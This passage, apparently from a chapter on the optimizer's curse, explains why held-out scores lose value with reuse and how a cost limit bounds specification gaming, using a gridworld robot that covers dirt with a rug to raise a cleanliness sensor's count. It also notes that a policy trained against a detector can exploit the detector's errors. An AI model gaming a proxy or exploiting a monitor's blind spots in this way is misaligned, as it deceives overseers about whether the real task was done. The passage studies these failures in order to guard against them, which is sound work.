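A more basic difficulty is that a policy can differ from a trusted one because it is better. AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol would have looked anomalous beside ordinary human play. Comparing policies can identify behavior to examine, but someone still has to judge whether that behavior is a fault or an improvement.

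Pan and colleagues suggest that developers could add a detector to the training objective to discourage unwanted behaviour. They warn that training would then optimise the policy against the detector, so the detector would need to be robust to that optimisation. It would become part of the proxy, and the policy could exploit its errors too.

### A score kept out of the search

Designers can check a result with a second score that the optimiser does not use. Ligot and Birattari did this with a second simulator, and Drela did it by calculating drag at speeds he had left out of the optimisation.

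In the earlier bell-curve example, the best of 1,000 candidates scored 4.6 and was worth 2.3. Suppose the designer measures that candidate with a second score, whose errors are as large as the first score's errors but independent of them. The search did not select for favourable errors in the second score, so on average the second score gives the correct value, 2.3.

This works only once. If the result is disappointing, the designer will probably change something, run the search again and check the second score again. Keeping the candidate with the best second score after several attempts selects for favourable errors in that score, so the optimizer's curse returns.

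The size of the effect follows from the earlier formulas. Among candidates with a score of about 4.6, worth has a mean of 2.3 and a standard deviation of 0.7. If the designer runs several independent searches and picks whichever winner has the highest second score, the average results are roughly as follows.

| Winners compared | Second score of the chosen one | Its actual worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
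| 10 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 5.4 | 3.3 |

Choosing by the second score still improves the result, from 2.3 to 3.3. But after 100 comparisons, that score overstates the candidate's worth by about 2 points, nearly as much as the original score did. The designer is slowly optimising for the second score, so it has become part of the objective. Designers who develop rewards by trial and error, as most of those surveyed by Booth and colleagues did, can easily do this without noticing.

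Designers can protect the second score by using it rarely or by replacing it after each use. Replacing it is easy when they only need to generate new simulated worlds, but harder when they must run more trials on a robot or ask more people for their judgement. A sensible compromise is to use one score during development and keep another for a single test at the end.

The second score must also have different errors from the first. A more accurate measurement of blur would not have shown that the evolved lens was 23 metres long. Drela's extra speeds were useful because the first objective did not include them. Once he added them to the objective, he needed different speeds to test the new design.

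### A cap on known ways to cheat

Designers who know exactly what a proxy leaves out can do better than look for warning signs. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a small task to show this. A robot moves around a five-by-five grid with four pieces of dirt and a bin. It can carry dirt to the bin one piece at a time or cover it with a rug. The proxy is a sensor's count of the cells that look clean, while the true reward counts the pieces that reach the bin.

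The sensor's count rises by one whenever the robot picks up or covers a piece of dirt. Each counted piece can end up in one of three ways.

| What happens to the dirt | Rise in sensor count | Deliveries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot takes it to the bin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The robot covers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot is still carrying it at the end | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first number in each row is the sum of the other two, so over any episode

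rise in sensor count = deliveries + cost

If the designer can keep the cost from exceeding some limit K, then

deliveries ≥ rise in sensor count − K

This holds in every episode, whatever the robot has learned. With K = 0, every rise in the sensor's count represents dirt in the bin. But the limit does not make the robot work, since a robot that stands still and delivers nothing also satisfies it.

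Osei trained a robot with a penalty of 2 points for each unit of cost, but did not test a strict limit. The penalised robot delivered two pieces and covered none, whereas a robot trained on the sensor alone had covered two and delivered none. The penalised robot's cost was 1, so it must have finished the episode still carrying a piece, although Osei describes its behaviour as free of such cases.

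The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the penalised robot also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500 and learned from recorded examples of honest cleaning. Both robots worked on a single layout. To enforce a strict limit, the designer would have to block the action that covers dirt, which is easy, and also stop the robot from picking up dirt too late to deliver it, which is harder.

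The guarantee is sound because Osei designed the world and could list everything that might happen to a piece of dirt. Marklund and colleagues doubt that anyone could make such a list for an agent running an electricity grid. Anything left off the list weakens the guarantee without warning. For example, if the cleaning robot could also push dirt out of the sensor's view, each piece it pushed away would raise the count by one without adding to the cost, and the designer would mistake it for a delivery.
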